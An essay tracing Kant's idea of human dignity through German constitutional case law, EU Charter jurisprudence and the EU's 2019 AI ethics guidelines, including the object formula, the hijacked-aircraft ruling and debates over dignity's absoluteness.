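# Kant's idea of human dignity in constitutional law, AI ethics guidelines and the EU AI Act

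## What did Kant mean by dignity?

Human dignity is the idea that every person has a standing that others must respect, whatever that person's rank or usefulness. Article 1 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 1 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union (the EU Charter) also protects it. The Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published by an expert group of the European Commission in April 2019, appeal to dignity. So does the EU AI Act, the Union's law on artificial intelligence, which bans some uses of AI. Lawyers and ethicists usually credit the idea to the Prussian philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), and above all to a short book he published in 1785. Kant argued that dignity has no equivalent, so nothing can outweigh it. A court or legislator can rely on this argument only if it means by dignity what Kant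 meant, and it must then also accept that nothing can outweigh dignity.

### The formula of humanity

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant looks for the supreme principle of morality. (Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy edition, so 4:429 is volume 4, page 429.) He thinks this principle must be a categorical imperative, a command that applies whatever a person wants. "Do not lie if you want to keep your good name" is a hypothetical imperative, because it doesn't apply to anyone who doesn't care about having one. Kant argues that there is only one categorical imperative, but that it has several formulas. Under the first, we must act only on maxims, or personal rules of action, that we could will as universal laws.

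The formula of humanity (4:429) requires each of us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". "Humanity" here means rational nature, not the human species.

Kant reaches the formula by elimination. He argues that an unconditional command must rest on something whose worth is unconditional. The objects we desire have worth only as long as we desire them. Our desires cannot give them absolute worth, since a rational being would rather be free of desires altogether. Beings without reason, which Kant calls things, have worth only as means, so only persons remain. Each of us necessarily regards our own existence as an end in itself, and every other rational being does so on the same rational ground, so the principle holds for all. Kant admits that the claim about other rational beings is a postulate and promises the grounds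 for it in the book's final section. The whole argument also shows only what must have absolute worth *if* there is a categorical imperative.

The best-known illustration is the false promise. A man in distress needs money and knows that he cannot repay a loan, but also that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay by a fixed date. Under the universal-law formula (4:422), Kant argues that the plan defeats itself because if everyone in difficulty made such promises, nobody would believe them or lend money on the basis of them. Under the formula of humanity, the man wrongs the lender. The lender cannot possibly agree to this way of acting or share its end, because the plan works only while the lender does not know what it is.

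A borrower who can repay and intends to still uses the lender as a means of getting money. But the lender knows the terms, can refuse them, and has a purpose of his own in the deal, such as earning interest. Kant's formula allows this because it forbids using people "merely" as a means. Every shop and hospital depends on people using one another in this way.

The test is whether the other person could share the end, not whether they like the result. In a footnote at 4:430, Kant refuses to replace the formula with the Golden Rule, partly because a criminal could cite that rule against the judge who punishes him. So punishing a prisoner does not count as merely using him just because he objects. People who neither harmed nor helped anyone would satisfy only the negative half of the formula, since Kant also wants us to make the ends of others our own as far as possible.

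### Price, dignity and autonomy

Kant's main discussion of dignity begins a few pages later, with the realm of ends (other translators write "kingdom"), an ideal community of rational beings who each give the common laws and obey them. Kant writes that everything in this realm has either a price or a dignity (4:434). Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent. Skill and hard work have a market price because they serve needs. Wit and a lively imagination have an affective price because they please us even when we need nothing. Dignity belongs to what is above all price and has no equivalent, and Kant's examples are keeping one's promises and benevolence from principle. Anyone who weighs these against things that have a price has already misunderstood them.

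Kant argues that the moral law determines the worth of everything else, so giving that law must itself have a worth beyond comparison. Whoever takes part in giving the law shares in that worth. He therefore concludes that autonomy is the ground of dignity in human beings and every other rational being (4:436).

For Kant, autonomy is the capacity of a rational will to be bound by moral laws that it gives itself. This is narrower than the everyday sense, also common in law, in which people act autonomously when they make their own choices without interference. A man who tells the truth only because he fears disgrace may be choosing freely in the everyday sense, but Kant calls his principle heteronomous because something other than the will's own law determines what he does.

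Kant mostly ties dignity to the capacity for morality, not to its successful use. At 4:435 he grants dignity to morality and to humanity "insofar as it is capable of morality", and at 4:440 he says that the dignity of humanity consists in the capacity to give universal law while being subject to it. In one sentence between these passages, he attributes sublimity and dignity to the person who fulfils all duties, which could suggest that only virtuous people have dignity. But the passages about capacity are more explicit, and any doctrine of equal dignity for all depends on them.

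Interpreters disagree about which capacity gives a being dignity. Some, including Allen Wood and Christine Korsgaard, hold that the ability to set ends for oneself is enough. Bader, in *The dignity of humanity*, objects that Kant rules this out in the later *Metaphysics of Morals*. Kant says there that understanding and the ability to set ends give a human being only a price, a worth based on usefulness. On Bader's reading, dignity requires what Kant calls pure practical reason, the power to do something because it is right. The passage is hard to reconcile with Wood and Korsgaard's view. If Bader is right, a being that could plan and choose but not act from duty would have no dignity in Kant's sense.

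### From ethics to law

*On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) shows that Kant's discussion of human dignity in the *Groundwork* (4:434–440) belongs to the formula about legislating in a kingdom of ends. Kant explains dignity there as self-legislation. Many commentators instead treat the formula of humanity as his statement of human dignity, but he states that formula at 4:429 without using the word "dignity".

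Dignity and being an end in itself are related in Kant's *Groundwork* (1785). Kant says that morality is the condition under which a rational being can be an end in itself (4:435), and that the formulas all express the same law (4:436). But people have dignity there because they can give themselves the moral law, and Kant does not define dignity as never being treated merely as a means.

*The Metaphysics of Morals*, published twelve years after the *Groundwork*, has two parts: the Doctrine of Right, which is Kant's theory of law, and the Doctrine of Virtue, which covers duties that law cannot enforce. In the Doctrine of Virtue, at 6:434–435 and 6:462, Kant explains dignity through the ban on using people merely as means: a human being is an end in itself and *in that* has a dignity. Von der Pfordten concludes that Kant changed his understanding of dignity between the two books, and asks why.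 But Kant does not entirely drop his earlier link between dignity and the capacity to give oneself moral laws. At 6:462 he adds "personality", his term for that capacity, in brackets after "dignity". Von der Pfordten points out that at least one later commentator omits the bracketed word when quoting the passage.

Von der Pfordten finds no significant treatment of human dignity in the Doctrine of Right, Kant's account of law. This is awkward for lawyers because Kant's phrases about ends and means, which closely resemble the German courts' later test against making a person a mere object, come from his ethics.

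Kant's theory of law starts instead from a single innate right to freedom (6:237), meaning independence from constraint by another person's choice, so far as that independence can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy*, people also have a duty to enter a civil condition, because they need one to realise and preserve this freedom. The right concerns outward relations between people, so barring a neighbour's door violates it but grovelling before the neighbour does not. The equal freedom of others is a built-in limit on this right, whereas dignity has no such limit.

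Several scholars think Kant's theory of law is still connected to dignity, but under another name. *The Moral Foundation of Right* (Guyer, 2024) derives Kant's basic principle of law from the central idea of his moral philosophy. A chapter in Brecher and Hirsch (2025) presents the innate right as the counterpart of our duty to treat humanity as an end. It argues that Kant recognizes only two kinds of practical reason, morality and prudent self-interest. Unless his theory of law is a bargain among self-interested people, as in Thomas Hobbes, it must therefore be part of morality, namely the part that others may enforce by coercion. Kant's wording supports this view, since he says that the innate right belongs to every human being by virtue of their humanity.

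The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because von der Pfordten describes where Kant uses the concept of human dignity, while his critics describe what Kant's theory of law rests on. Kant does offer a foundation for legal rights, but it leads to equal freedom and not to a separate legal right to dignity, which he did not set out.

### A value or a rank?

On the common reading, dignity is a value, an absolute inner worth that every human being has and that is the reason others must respect them. Bader names Korsgaard, Wood and Guyer as the chief defenders of this kind of reading, which has good textual support. Kant equates dignity with "inner worth" at 4:435, and in a passage from *The Metaphysics of Morals* that appears in *Kant and Respect*, he describes respect as recognising in others a worth that has no price and no equivalent.

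Sensen (2009), in *Kant's Conception of Human Dignity*, argues that this picture rests on a few passages and does not hold up against all of Kant's uses of the word. He finds in them an older, Stoic idea of elevation. On this reading, something has dignity when it stands above something else, and the context tells us above what and why. A monarch has dignity as the ruler of subjects, and human beings have it over the rest of nature because they are free. Even the passage on price and dignity, as Sensen reads it, is about morality standing above every other motive. The *Groundwork* puts the word "prerogative" in brackets after "dignity" at 4:438, which is hard to explain if Kant had only an inner value in mind. *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’* points out that Kant also writes of the dignity of the nobility and of the chief of state, but it takes the phrase "dignity of humanity" as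 a sign that he was leaving the Roman idea of rank behind.

The dispute matters because it determines whether dignity can justify moral duties. If dignity is a value, we can argue that nobody may torture people because they have dignity. In the later book *Kant on Human Dignity*, Sensen argues that a moral command that depended on a value would be heteronomous. Respect for others therefore has to be a direct command of reason, and dignity is not a further reason for it. A constitution that derives rights from dignity is thus relying on something like the value reading.

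The reading of dignity as a value has trouble with trade-offs. Suppose an official could stop five people from being used as mere means by using one person that way. If dignity is a value, five instances of it seem to outweigh one. Bader argues that calling the value infinite rules out trading a person for a thing, but not trading one person for several. Defenders can answer that some values should be respected, not maximised. Bader replies that the same value then cannot also explain the duty to help others, which does require us to promote something. He concludes that dignity is a status that determines whose standpoint our maxims must be able to accommodate. This gives dignity a larger role than Sensen does. The argument is not decisive, because a defender of the value reading could give up the demand that one value explain both kinds of duty. But on either reading, Kant's own text rules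 out weighing five people against one, because he writes that dignity has no equivalent.

### Duties to oneself

The formula of humanity also applies to how people treat themselves, and this is where Kant is furthest from modern habits of thought. "I cannot dispose of the human being in my own person", he writes at 4:429, and he rules out maiming, corrupting or killing oneself. He argues that someone who commits suicide to escape misery uses himself as a means of keeping life bearable until its end. Many readers will find that argument strained. Kant leaves the hard cases, such as amputating a limb to save one's life, for another occasion.

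A person cannot waive a duty to themselves by consenting to its breach. If they could, they could release themselves whenever they liked, and there would be no duty at all. The deeper reason comes from Kant's account of autonomy, in which a person is bound by laws that their own reason makes. The wish to be released comes from inclination, which has no authority to release anyone.

The Doctrine of Virtue adds duties against lying, avarice and servility. In its harshest line, Kant says that whoever makes himself a worm cannot complain afterwards when people trample on him. *Wer sich aber zum Wurm macht*, an article named after the line, argues that others still ought not to step on such a person, though the line alone seems to imply that one can forfeit one's dignity. The duties not to degrade oneself are all duties of virtue, so others may not enforce them. A Kantian can therefore consistently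 hold that degrading oneself is wrong and that the state should not prevent it.

### Five features for comparison

Later legal and ethical texts can depart from Kant at any of five points.

1. Dignity rests on moral self-legislation. A text that rests it on free choice, or on creation in God's image, has a different foundation even if it arrives at the same rules.
2. It admits no trade-offs. A court that balances a person's dignity against public security has given it a price, in Kant's sense of the word.
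3. It forbids mere use and permits use in general. The question is always whether the person affected could share the end.
4. It binds every agent, in dealings with others and also towards oneself. A rule that restrains only the state covers part of this ground.
5. It belongs to rational beings as such. Kant speaks of "the human being, and in general every rational being", so membership of the species is not what counts. This opens the door to rational beings that are not human, and it leaves the position of infants and of people with severe dementia unclear. Kant does not help much here: as Sensen, in *Respect Towards Elderly Demented Patients*, observes, even *The Metaphysics of Morals*, his most direct treatment of particular duties, says nothing about such cases.

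## How did German constitutional law turn dignity into a ban on treating people as objects?

Under Article 1(1) of the Basic Law, human dignity is "inviolable", and respecting and protecting it is "the duty of all state authority". The provision does not define dignity or mention objects, means or ends. Lawyers and judges worked out the ban on treating people as objects after 1949.

Their choice matters because the dignity clause has no exceptions. Parliament may restrict other basic rights, even the right to life, if the restriction passes the proportionality test, which compares how far it limits the right with how important its aim is. Dignity has no clause that allows restrictions, as Lepsius explains in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* (2006), so any violation makes a law unconstitutional. Article 79(3) even bars constitutional amendments that affect the principle. This matches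 Kant's view that dignity has no equivalent.

### An "uninterpreted thesis"

The Parliamentary Council wrote the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, with the crimes of the Nazi state in mind. It started from an expert draft whose first sentence said that the state exists for the sake of human beings, not the other way round. The Council's editing committee settled on the Basic Law's present opening words on 13 December 1948, three days after the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Rensmann (2024), in *Inalienable Human Rights*, shows that the drafters used the Declaration as a model and that the first two paragraphs of Article 1 closely follow its preamble.

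On 23 September 1948 Theodor Heuss, a liberal who later became West Germany's first president, called dignity an "uninterpreted thesis". One person could understand it theologically, he said, another philosophically and a third ethically. His opinion carried weight because neither large party had a majority and they often needed the votes of his Free Democrats. Rosemarie Will, a constitutional judge in the state of Brandenburg, writes in *Blätter für deutsche und internationale Politik* (2004) that motions to describe dignity as God-given failed in October 1948 and again in May 1949.

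### Dürig's formula and its source

The law professor Günter Dürig gave the clause its best-known interpretation in an article of 1956 and a commentary of 1958. Under his object formula, the state violates dignity when it degrades an actual human being to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity. Dürig thought people could agree on what violates dignity even though no one could give a binding definition of it. His commentary remained unchanged in a leading handbook until 2003.

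In Dürig's formula, "mere means" recalls Kant's formula of humanity, and "replaceable quantity" recalls what Kant says about things with a price. Yet von der Pfordten observes that Dürig never refers to Kant when interpreting human dignity. According to *The Basic Law at 60* (2010), others used similar formulas at the time, so Dürig may have picked up the language without going back to Kant's books.

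Dürig himself named a Christian source, writing in 1952 that, until someone proved otherwise, one must presume the Basic Law had adopted the Christian concept of the person, consciously or not. *Ljudsko dostojanstvo između pravnodogmatičkih i filozofskih zahtjeva* (Franeta, 2011), a study of his thought, notes his remark, made almost with regret, that lawyers could not appeal to God. The Christian premise also affected his conclusions. Dürig thought that artificial insemination with a donor's sperm violated dignity, partly because it made the husband replaceable. But Kant's test is whether the person affected could share the end, and a husband who wants the child plainly can.

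Will argues for a Kantian source. Hermann von Mangoldt, a leading member of the Council, said there could be no human dignity without recognition of a responsible and inwardly free personality. Will thinks this points above all to Kant, whose argument needs no religious premise and so suited a divided assembly. But von Mangoldt did not name Kant in this remark, and a Christian could have said the same thing.

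According to Rensmann, the drafting records do not convincingly support Dürig's presumption either, although his reading prevailed for about two decades. Dürig later described his method as a "blind flight" with a compass he had put together himself. Heuss's remark fits the records better than either account, because the Council agreed on the word "dignity" but left its members free to disagree about the reason for it.

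Dürig's own account of the person is still partly Kantian. In a passage quoted in Böckenförde's *Angriff auf Artikel 1 GG* (2004), Dürig says that spirit lifts human beings above impersonal nature and enables them to determine themselves and shape their surroundings. For Dürig, dignity depends on having this capacity, which everyone has equally, and not on how well a person uses it. Kant also ties dignity to a capacity, but a narrower one, the capacity to bind oneself by moral law. Dürig's would also cover someone who shapes a life with no thought of duty.

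### The Court tries out the formula

By the 1950s, the Federal Constitutional Court was using the idea that people must not be treated as objects. A case about a compulsory household survey shows how the court applied it. A Bavarian woman refused to answer the survey's 60 questions, and the authorities fined her 100 marks. Some of the questions asked who in the household had gone on holiday, where they went, how they travelled and what kind of accommodation they used.

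In its microcensus decision, the *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), the Court held that the state may not claim the power to forcibly register and catalogue a person's entire personality. Doing so would treat the person as a thing open to analysis in every respect, even if the data were anonymous. The Court nevertheless upheld the survey's questions about holidays because they concerned conduct in the outside world, not the intimate sphere, and the statisticians had to make the answers anonymous. It did not have to decide how many harmless questions the state could ask before it was cataloguing the whole person.

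A year later, the Court ruled on a constitutional amendment that Parliament had passed to let the authorities intercept private communications without telling the people concerned. In this wiretapping decision, which Will quotes, the Court said that general formulas about mere objects can only indicate the direction in which violations lie. It noted that people are often mere objects of the law, because they have to obey it whatever their interests. Treatment violates dignity only if it calls a person's status as a subject into question in principle or arbitrarily disregards their dignity. To count as a violation, treatment by public officials must express contempt for the value a human being has as a person.

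The Federal Constitutional Court (1970) upheld the amendment by five votes to three. According to the European Court of Human Rights (1978), it struck down the accompanying statute only where the statute ruled out telling people even when this would do no harm. Justices Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp would have declared the amendment void.

The majority's remark about obeying the law is compatible with Kant, who objects only to treating people *merely* as means. But requiring contempt for a violation conflicts with his view. In Kant's example of a false promise, the borrower wrongs the lender even if he likes and admires him. Dürig also attacked this requirement, because he thought that making a violation depend on the official's attitude weakened an absolute guarantee.

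The Court came closest to Kant's wording in its life imprisonment judgment of 1977. It applied the principle that each person must always be "an end in himself" to all areas of law and forbade making anyone "the mere tool of the state" (in a translation reprinted by Lepsius). It upheld life sentences for murder but required that prisoners have a real prospect of release under statutory rules, not only through a pardon. This conclusion did not come from Kant, who thought that murderers should be executed.

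### The hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man circled over Frankfurt in a small plane and threatened to crash it into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. Parliament passed the Aviation Security Act in response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to stop them. Six people who often flew challenged the provision.

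The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the law void. One reason was that the federation had no power to use military weapons in a domestic emergency of this kind. As Lepsius points out, the Court could have relied on that reason alone, but parliament might then have changed the constitution and passed the law again. Because the Court also based its ruling on dignity, parliament could not do this.

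The judges reasoned that passengers and crew on a hijacked plane can no longer control what happens to them and that the hijackers already treat them as objects. In the judges' view, a state that shoots the plane down does the same, because it kills them as a means of saving others and decides on its own whether they live, although they are victims whom it ought to protect.

The government's side had several answers, and the Court rejected them all.

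- **The passengers are doomed anyway.** The Court replied that life and dignity have the same protection however long a person has left to live. Officials also usually cannot know that the passengers will die. Pilots' and cabin crew's associations had told the judges that interceptor pilots see little of what happens on board, that messages from the cabin are unreliable and that the situation can change within seconds.
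- **People who board a plane accept the risk.** The Court called this presumed consent "an entirely preposterous fiction".
- **The passengers have become part of the weapon.** For the Court, this argument openly turned people into parts of a thing.
- **Citizens may have to sacrifice themselves for the community.** The Court left open whether such a duty exists. It could at most apply to attacks aimed at destroying the state and its legal order, which the Act did not concern.
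- **The state must protect the people on the ground.** It must, the Court agreed, but only by means that the constitution allows.

If only the attackers are on board, the state may shoot down the plane. The Court argued that the state still treats them as subjects, because it holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can save themselves at any time by giving up the plan. The judges first found that the attackers' dignity was intact, and only then applied the proportionality test and weighed their lives against those of the people on the ground. The provision was void even for this case, because the federation still lacked the power to enact it.

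The treatment of the attackers fits Kant well, since a wrongdoer's objection is not enough to show that the state merely uses him. The passengers are a harder case, because it isn't obvious that the state uses them at all. The borrower in Kant's example needs the lender's money, but the air force's plan would work just as well if the plane had no passengers. Their deaths are a foreseen result of the rescue but contribute nothing to it. A passenger who was certain to die anyway could also share the aim of saving the people below.

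Kant's claim that dignity has no equivalent gives the Court better support, because on that view the state cannot justify killing a hundred passengers to save a thousand people on the ground. But the thousand have dignity too, so this does not explain why the state should let them die. The Court's answer depends on ranking the duty not to kill above the duty to rescue. According to Franeta, Dürig similarly gave respect for dignity priority over its protection. Kant's ethics supports this ranking, because it always forbids using others merely as means but requires us to promote their ends only as far as we can. The judgment is therefore defensible on Kantian grounds, though its claim that the passengers are a "means" is its weakest step.

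Otto Schily, the interior minister at the time, had argued that the state's duty to protect life could require it to sacrifice the people on the plane. Lepsius welcomes the Court's refusal to let collective security override individual rights, but sees a drawback in that Parliament may not authorize such a sacrifice in advance, so whoever has to act in an emergency cannot rely on the law for permission. The Court expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister who ordered the plane shot down anyway.

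### When the person consents

Unlike the 2006 judgment, where nobody had actually consented, the peep-show ruling of 15 December 1981 involved real consent. It came from the Federal Administrative Court, Germany's highest court for most disputes with public authorities. In a peep show, a woman undressed on a stage surrounded by booths, where customers inserted coins to open a viewing window. The court held that the authorities had to refuse a licence because the coin mechanism and the one-sided view from closed booths gave the woman the role of an object. It did not condemn striptease as such. The woman's consent made no difference, because the judges regarded dignity as an objective value that an individual cannot waive.

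Kant would agree that the woman's consent is not decisive. But he held that others may not enforce a person's duties to herself, and the court let the state enforce such a duty. It is also doubtful that the customers used her merely as a means, since she knew the terms and was earning a living.

Horst Dreier, a legal philosopher in Würzburg, criticised rulings of this kind in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2001). Courts had banned several shows although nobody doubted that the performers took part voluntarily. In Dreier's view, such bans deny people the authority to decide what injures their own dignity and let judges read their own worldview into the clause.

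Dreier also criticizes the object formula more broadly. He considers it partly circular, because it explains a violation of dignity (*Würde*) as degradation (*Herabwürdigung*), and so wide that almost any dispute can fall under it. One man took his case through three courts because official letters printed the "ö" in his name as "oe". Others complained about having to submit expense receipts, and lawyers complained about having to wear robes in court. Judges mostly rejected such claims, but Dreier worries more about the ones they accept. A Frankfurt court found a violation where the authorities had given a suspected drug dealer an emetic. Dreier remarks that the court needed only two or three sentences to get from Kant's "end in itself" through the object formula to that result.

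Arthur Schopenhauer had already made much the same objection to Kant's principle, which he said was vague and needed special explanation every time anyone applied it. The objection is fair, but it does not make the formula useless. The formula works in the aircraft case because the judges explain in detail what the state does to the passengers and why none of the excuses changes that. The peep-show ruling is weaker because it does not convincingly identify whom the show wrongs.

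### Can dignity be weighed after all?

Dreier also describes a dilemma for courts. If they reserve dignity for extreme cases such as torture and slavery, it can stay absolute but will seldom apply in a functioning democracy. If they extend it to everyday disputes, they will have to balance it against other interests.

Matthias Herdegen, whose commentary replaced Dürig's in 2003, wrote that everyone has a claim to dignity, but that the kind and degree of protection can depend on the circumstances. He even thought that inflicting pain on someone to save lives might not violate that person's dignity. Böckenförde, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, objected that a guarantee is no longer inviolable if its protection comes in degrees. He also insisted that Dürig had meant the object formula as a guideline, not a test to apply mechanically.

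Will disagrees with both Böckenförde and Herdegen. Against Böckenförde, she argues that calling dignity inviolable does not settle whether a violation has occurred, so a judge still has to decide. She also rejects Herdegen's passage on torture. He argued that, because of the lives at stake, there was no violation to justify, rather than openly weighing one person's dignity against other people's lives. Will thinks this gives up a settled conviction that torture always violates dignity. *The Basic Law at 60* records that Herdegen later abandoned the position after considerable criticism.

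Applying any absolute rule requires some judgment about what falls under it. Under Kant's rule, someone has to judge when use becomes mere use, but that judgment is about how one person treats another. Herdegen's passage allows the benefit to third parties to determine whether the treatment counts as a violation, which reintroduces weighing through the definition of a violation. The 2006 judgment rules this out for the passengers, whose treatment remains a violation even though it would save other lives.

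The Court often combines an absolutely protected core with rights that parliament can limit. When it reviewed the bugging of homes in 2004, it held that no public interest, however strong, could justify intruding on the core of private life. Outside that core, it weighs the intrusion against the public interest, and it mostly takes this approach to personal data. In its census judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court (1983) recognised a right to informational self-determination, meaning control over one's own data, which it based on the freedom to develop one's personality together with human dignity. Parliament can limit this right by a proportionate law.

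On 16 February 2023, the Court applied the same right to police software in Hesse and Hamburg that could link stored data and search it for new connections. It accepted that the police may analyse data in this way, but held that the two state laws failed the proportionality test because they allowed far-reaching analysis without first requiring a serious enough danger. The right rests partly on dignity, but the judges decided the case on proportionality and did not need to find that the police had catalogued anyone's whole personality or treated anyone as a mere object.

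## How did dignity pass from the EU Charter into AI ethics guidelines?

Article 1 of the EU Charter reads: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The wording closely follows the Basic Law. Eurac Research's *The 1st of all EU-r rights* traces the German influence to Roman Herzog, who chaired the convention that drafted the Charter. Herzog was a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court and had co-edited the handbook in which Dürig's commentary on dignity appeared.

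The Basic Law places the duty to respect dignity on the state, but the Charter's drafters did not say in Article 1 who owes that duty. Article 51 addresses the Charter to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law. Its scope is therefore narrower than that of Kant's command, which binds everyone. A company that builds an AI system generally has duties of this kind only if another law imposes them.

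Courts interpret the Charter with the help of official Explanations, which are not law. The current version, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces in *Article 1*, describes dignity as both a right in itself and the "real basis" of all the other rights. Nobody may therefore use a Charter right, such as freedom of expression, to harm another person's dignity. Dignity is also part of the substance of every Charter right, so authorities must respect it even when they restrict a right. The Explanations cite the Universal Declaration of 1948 and a 2001 judgment of the EU Court of Justice, but they do not mention Kant, or ends and means.

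### What the Court of Justice has said

The 2001 judgment, Netherlands v Parliament, concerned a directive on patents for biotechnological inventions. The Dutch government wanted the Court to annul the directive, arguing in part that patents on isolated parts of the human body reduce "living human matter to a means to an end" (European Patent Office, 2002, abridged text).

The judges accepted that they had to ensure respect for dignity, but they did not define it. Instead, they reviewed the directive's safeguards. Nobody can patent the human body, or a gene as it occurs in nature. An inventor can patent a gene sequence only by describing the method of sequencing and the industrial use. The directive also excludes human cloning and the commercial use of embryos from patenting. The judges concluded that the human body "effectively remains unavailable and inalienable" and dismissed the case.

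They never answered the Dutch argument about means and ends. A Kantian could have replied that the formula of humanity protects persons, and an isolated gene is not a person. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (6:423), Kant does treat selling a tooth for transplantation as a partial suicide. But the seller gives up part of himself, which nobody has to do for a company to patent a sequence.

The Omega case (2004) shows how much freedom the lack of a definition leaves member states. The company Omega ran a "laserdrome" in Bonn, where players fired laser guns at sensors on the walls and on each other's jackets. In September 1994 the city's police authority banned games of "playing at killing" people, with a fine of 10,000 marks for each game played in breach. Omega used equipment from a British company that sold the game lawfully in the United Kingdom, so it argued that the ban violated the freedom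 to provide services across the EU.

The case reached Germany's Federal Administrative Court, which had also decided the peep-show case. In the judgment, which Trüe reprints in *Introduction to EU Law*, the court said that the game violated dignity because it could awaken or strengthen an attitude that denies other people's right to respect, even though it did not degrade the players' opponents. The court also said that players could not waive dignity for the sake of entertainment.

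This goes well beyond the object formula, because the judges could not identify anyone who was treated as an object in the game. Kant's closest argument is that cruelty to animals dulls a feeling that is useful for morality towards other people (6:443). But he counts avoiding such cruelty as a duty to oneself, which the state may not enforce.

The Court of Justice upheld the ban. It held that EU law protects dignity as a general principle, and that Germany could restrict trade to protect dignity as Germans understood it, even if other member states did not share that understanding. The German judges had thought that dignity might be too important for any further test of proportionality, but the Court of Justice still asked whether the ban went further than necessary. According to *Community law does not preclude the prohibition imposed in Germany* (2004), it did not, because it covered only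 the version of the game in which players shot at people. Applying this test didn't give dignity a price in Kant's sense, since the judges were examining a measure meant to protect dignity and nobody had argued that trade justified violating it.

Later cases have added examples, mostly about migrants. *Migrating with Dignity* (Bačić Selanec and Petrić, 2021) finds that the Court of Justice rarely bases a decision on Article 1 alone and usually reads it together with more specific rights, such as the ban on degrading treatment. States must meet the basic needs even of asylum seekers who turn violent. They may not test whether someone is gay, or accept an applicant's own films of sexual acts as proof. They may not hold people awaiting deportation with ordinary prisoners, even if the detainees consent.

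Bačić Selanec and Petrić see the "Kantian" object formula behind this case law, at least at first sight. The rulings on tests and films support this reading, because such evidence turns the applicant into something for officials to examine. Their evidence about the foundations of dignity in EU law is weaker. They quote the Explanations and an opinion by the Court's Advocate General in Omega, who bases dignity "simply on humanity". Neither passage refers to ends or means, and a Catholic theologian could accept both.

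### From "data subjects" to "moral subjects"

In June 2018 the European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) puts dignity first in a list of fundamental rights. The group describes dignity as the idea that every human being has an "intrinsic worth", and asks that AI systems treat people with respect as individuals, "rather than merely as data subjects".

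That was an odd contrast, because "data subject" is the term in EU data protection law for anyone whose personal data is processed, and it comes with rights. The consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and the group published its final text on 8 April 2019. In the final text, people are to receive the respect due to them as moral subjects, rather than merely as "objects to be sifted, sorted, scored, herded, conditioned or manipulated".

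The new sentence is much closer to German constitutional law, because it opposes subjects to objects. A likely reason is the influence of Eric Hilgendorf, a professor of criminal law in Würzburg and a member of the group, whose essay on dignity the group cites in its footnotes. The word "merely" also matters, as it does in Kant. Under this wording, a hospital may sort patients by urgency and a bank may score borrowers, as long as they don't treat these people merely as objects.

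"Intrinsic worth" comes from a different source, which the group cites in both versions: McCrudden's *Human Dignity and Judicial Interpretation of Human Rights* (2008), a survey of how courts use the concept of dignity. McCrudden finds a small core that most users share, including the idea that people have intrinsic worth simply because they are human. Beyond that core, he finds that the meaning of dignity varies "significantly from jurisdiction to jurisdiction". The guidelines' definition is therefore limited to what lawyers from many traditions agree on. It also bases dignity on being human, whereas Kant attributes dignity to all rational beings.

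### How dignity became human oversight

The group wanted to turn rights into instructions for engineers, and the draft used dignity as an example. It derived the principle of autonomy from dignity, reasoning that because human beings are valuable, they should be free to make choices about their own lives. It then derived informed consent from autonomy, because people making those choices need enough information to agree or refuse.

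The group took the principles themselves from AI4People, a project led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi. The project had sorted dozens of existing AI principles under four headings from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's textbook of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. It then added a fifth, explicability. In this scheme, autonomy meant respect for people's self-determination and choices.

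In the final text, the group dropped beneficence as a separate principle and put "respect for human autonomy" first. The first of seven practical requirements, human agency and oversight, follows from this principle. Users should be able to make informed decisions about a system, and people should be able to supervise it. They may step into each decision, monitor the system as it runs, or keep overall command, including over whether to use it. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act takes up this requirement.

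Kant derived dignity from autonomy, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. In the guidelines, people have dignity because they are human, and respect for their choices follows from that. Both accounts rule out manipulation. A person steered by a recommender system that exploits a weakness is in much the same position as the lender in Kant's example, who hands over money on a false promise of repayment.

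Dignity and informed consent lead to different results when the person knows and agrees. Suppose an insurer offers a discount to customers who let an AI system monitor and score everything they do at home. If the terms are clear and customers can easily refuse, the requirement of informed consent is met. Kant would still ask whether a customer who trades so much of her private life for a small discount is failing in a duty to herself. German judges and the Court of Justice have also refused to let consent settle questions of dignity. The draft's step from dignity to consent is therefore hard to reconcile with the case law on dignity.

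A second change concerns trade-offs. In the draft, the group wrote that there was "no set way" to resolve tensions between principles. In the final text, it added that some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute and may not be balanced against other interests. This is Kant's view and the German one. But under the principle of autonomy, the group asks only that AI systems not "unjustifiably" coerce, deceive or manipulate people. An engineer reading that principle may reasonably ask what would justify manipulating people, even though the right to dignity, set out two pages earlier, rules out treating them as mere objects to be manipulated, whatever the benefit.

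### Red lines that became concerns

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and a member of the group, called the guidelines lukewarm and deliberately vague in *Der Tagesspiegel* on the day they came out. The group had asked him and a colleague to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and their list included autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. Metzinger wrote that industry representatives objected to the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable", and that both disappeared. He counted only four ethicists among the 52 members and described the result as "ethics washing", a display of ethics that helps companies put off binding law. He still considered the guidelines the best of their kind in the world.

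The published texts support his main point. The draft has a section on "critical concerns", and the final version uses the same phrase. Calling state scoring of citizens a concern suggests that it only needs monitoring, which seems inconsistent with the document's ban on treating people merely as objects to be scored.

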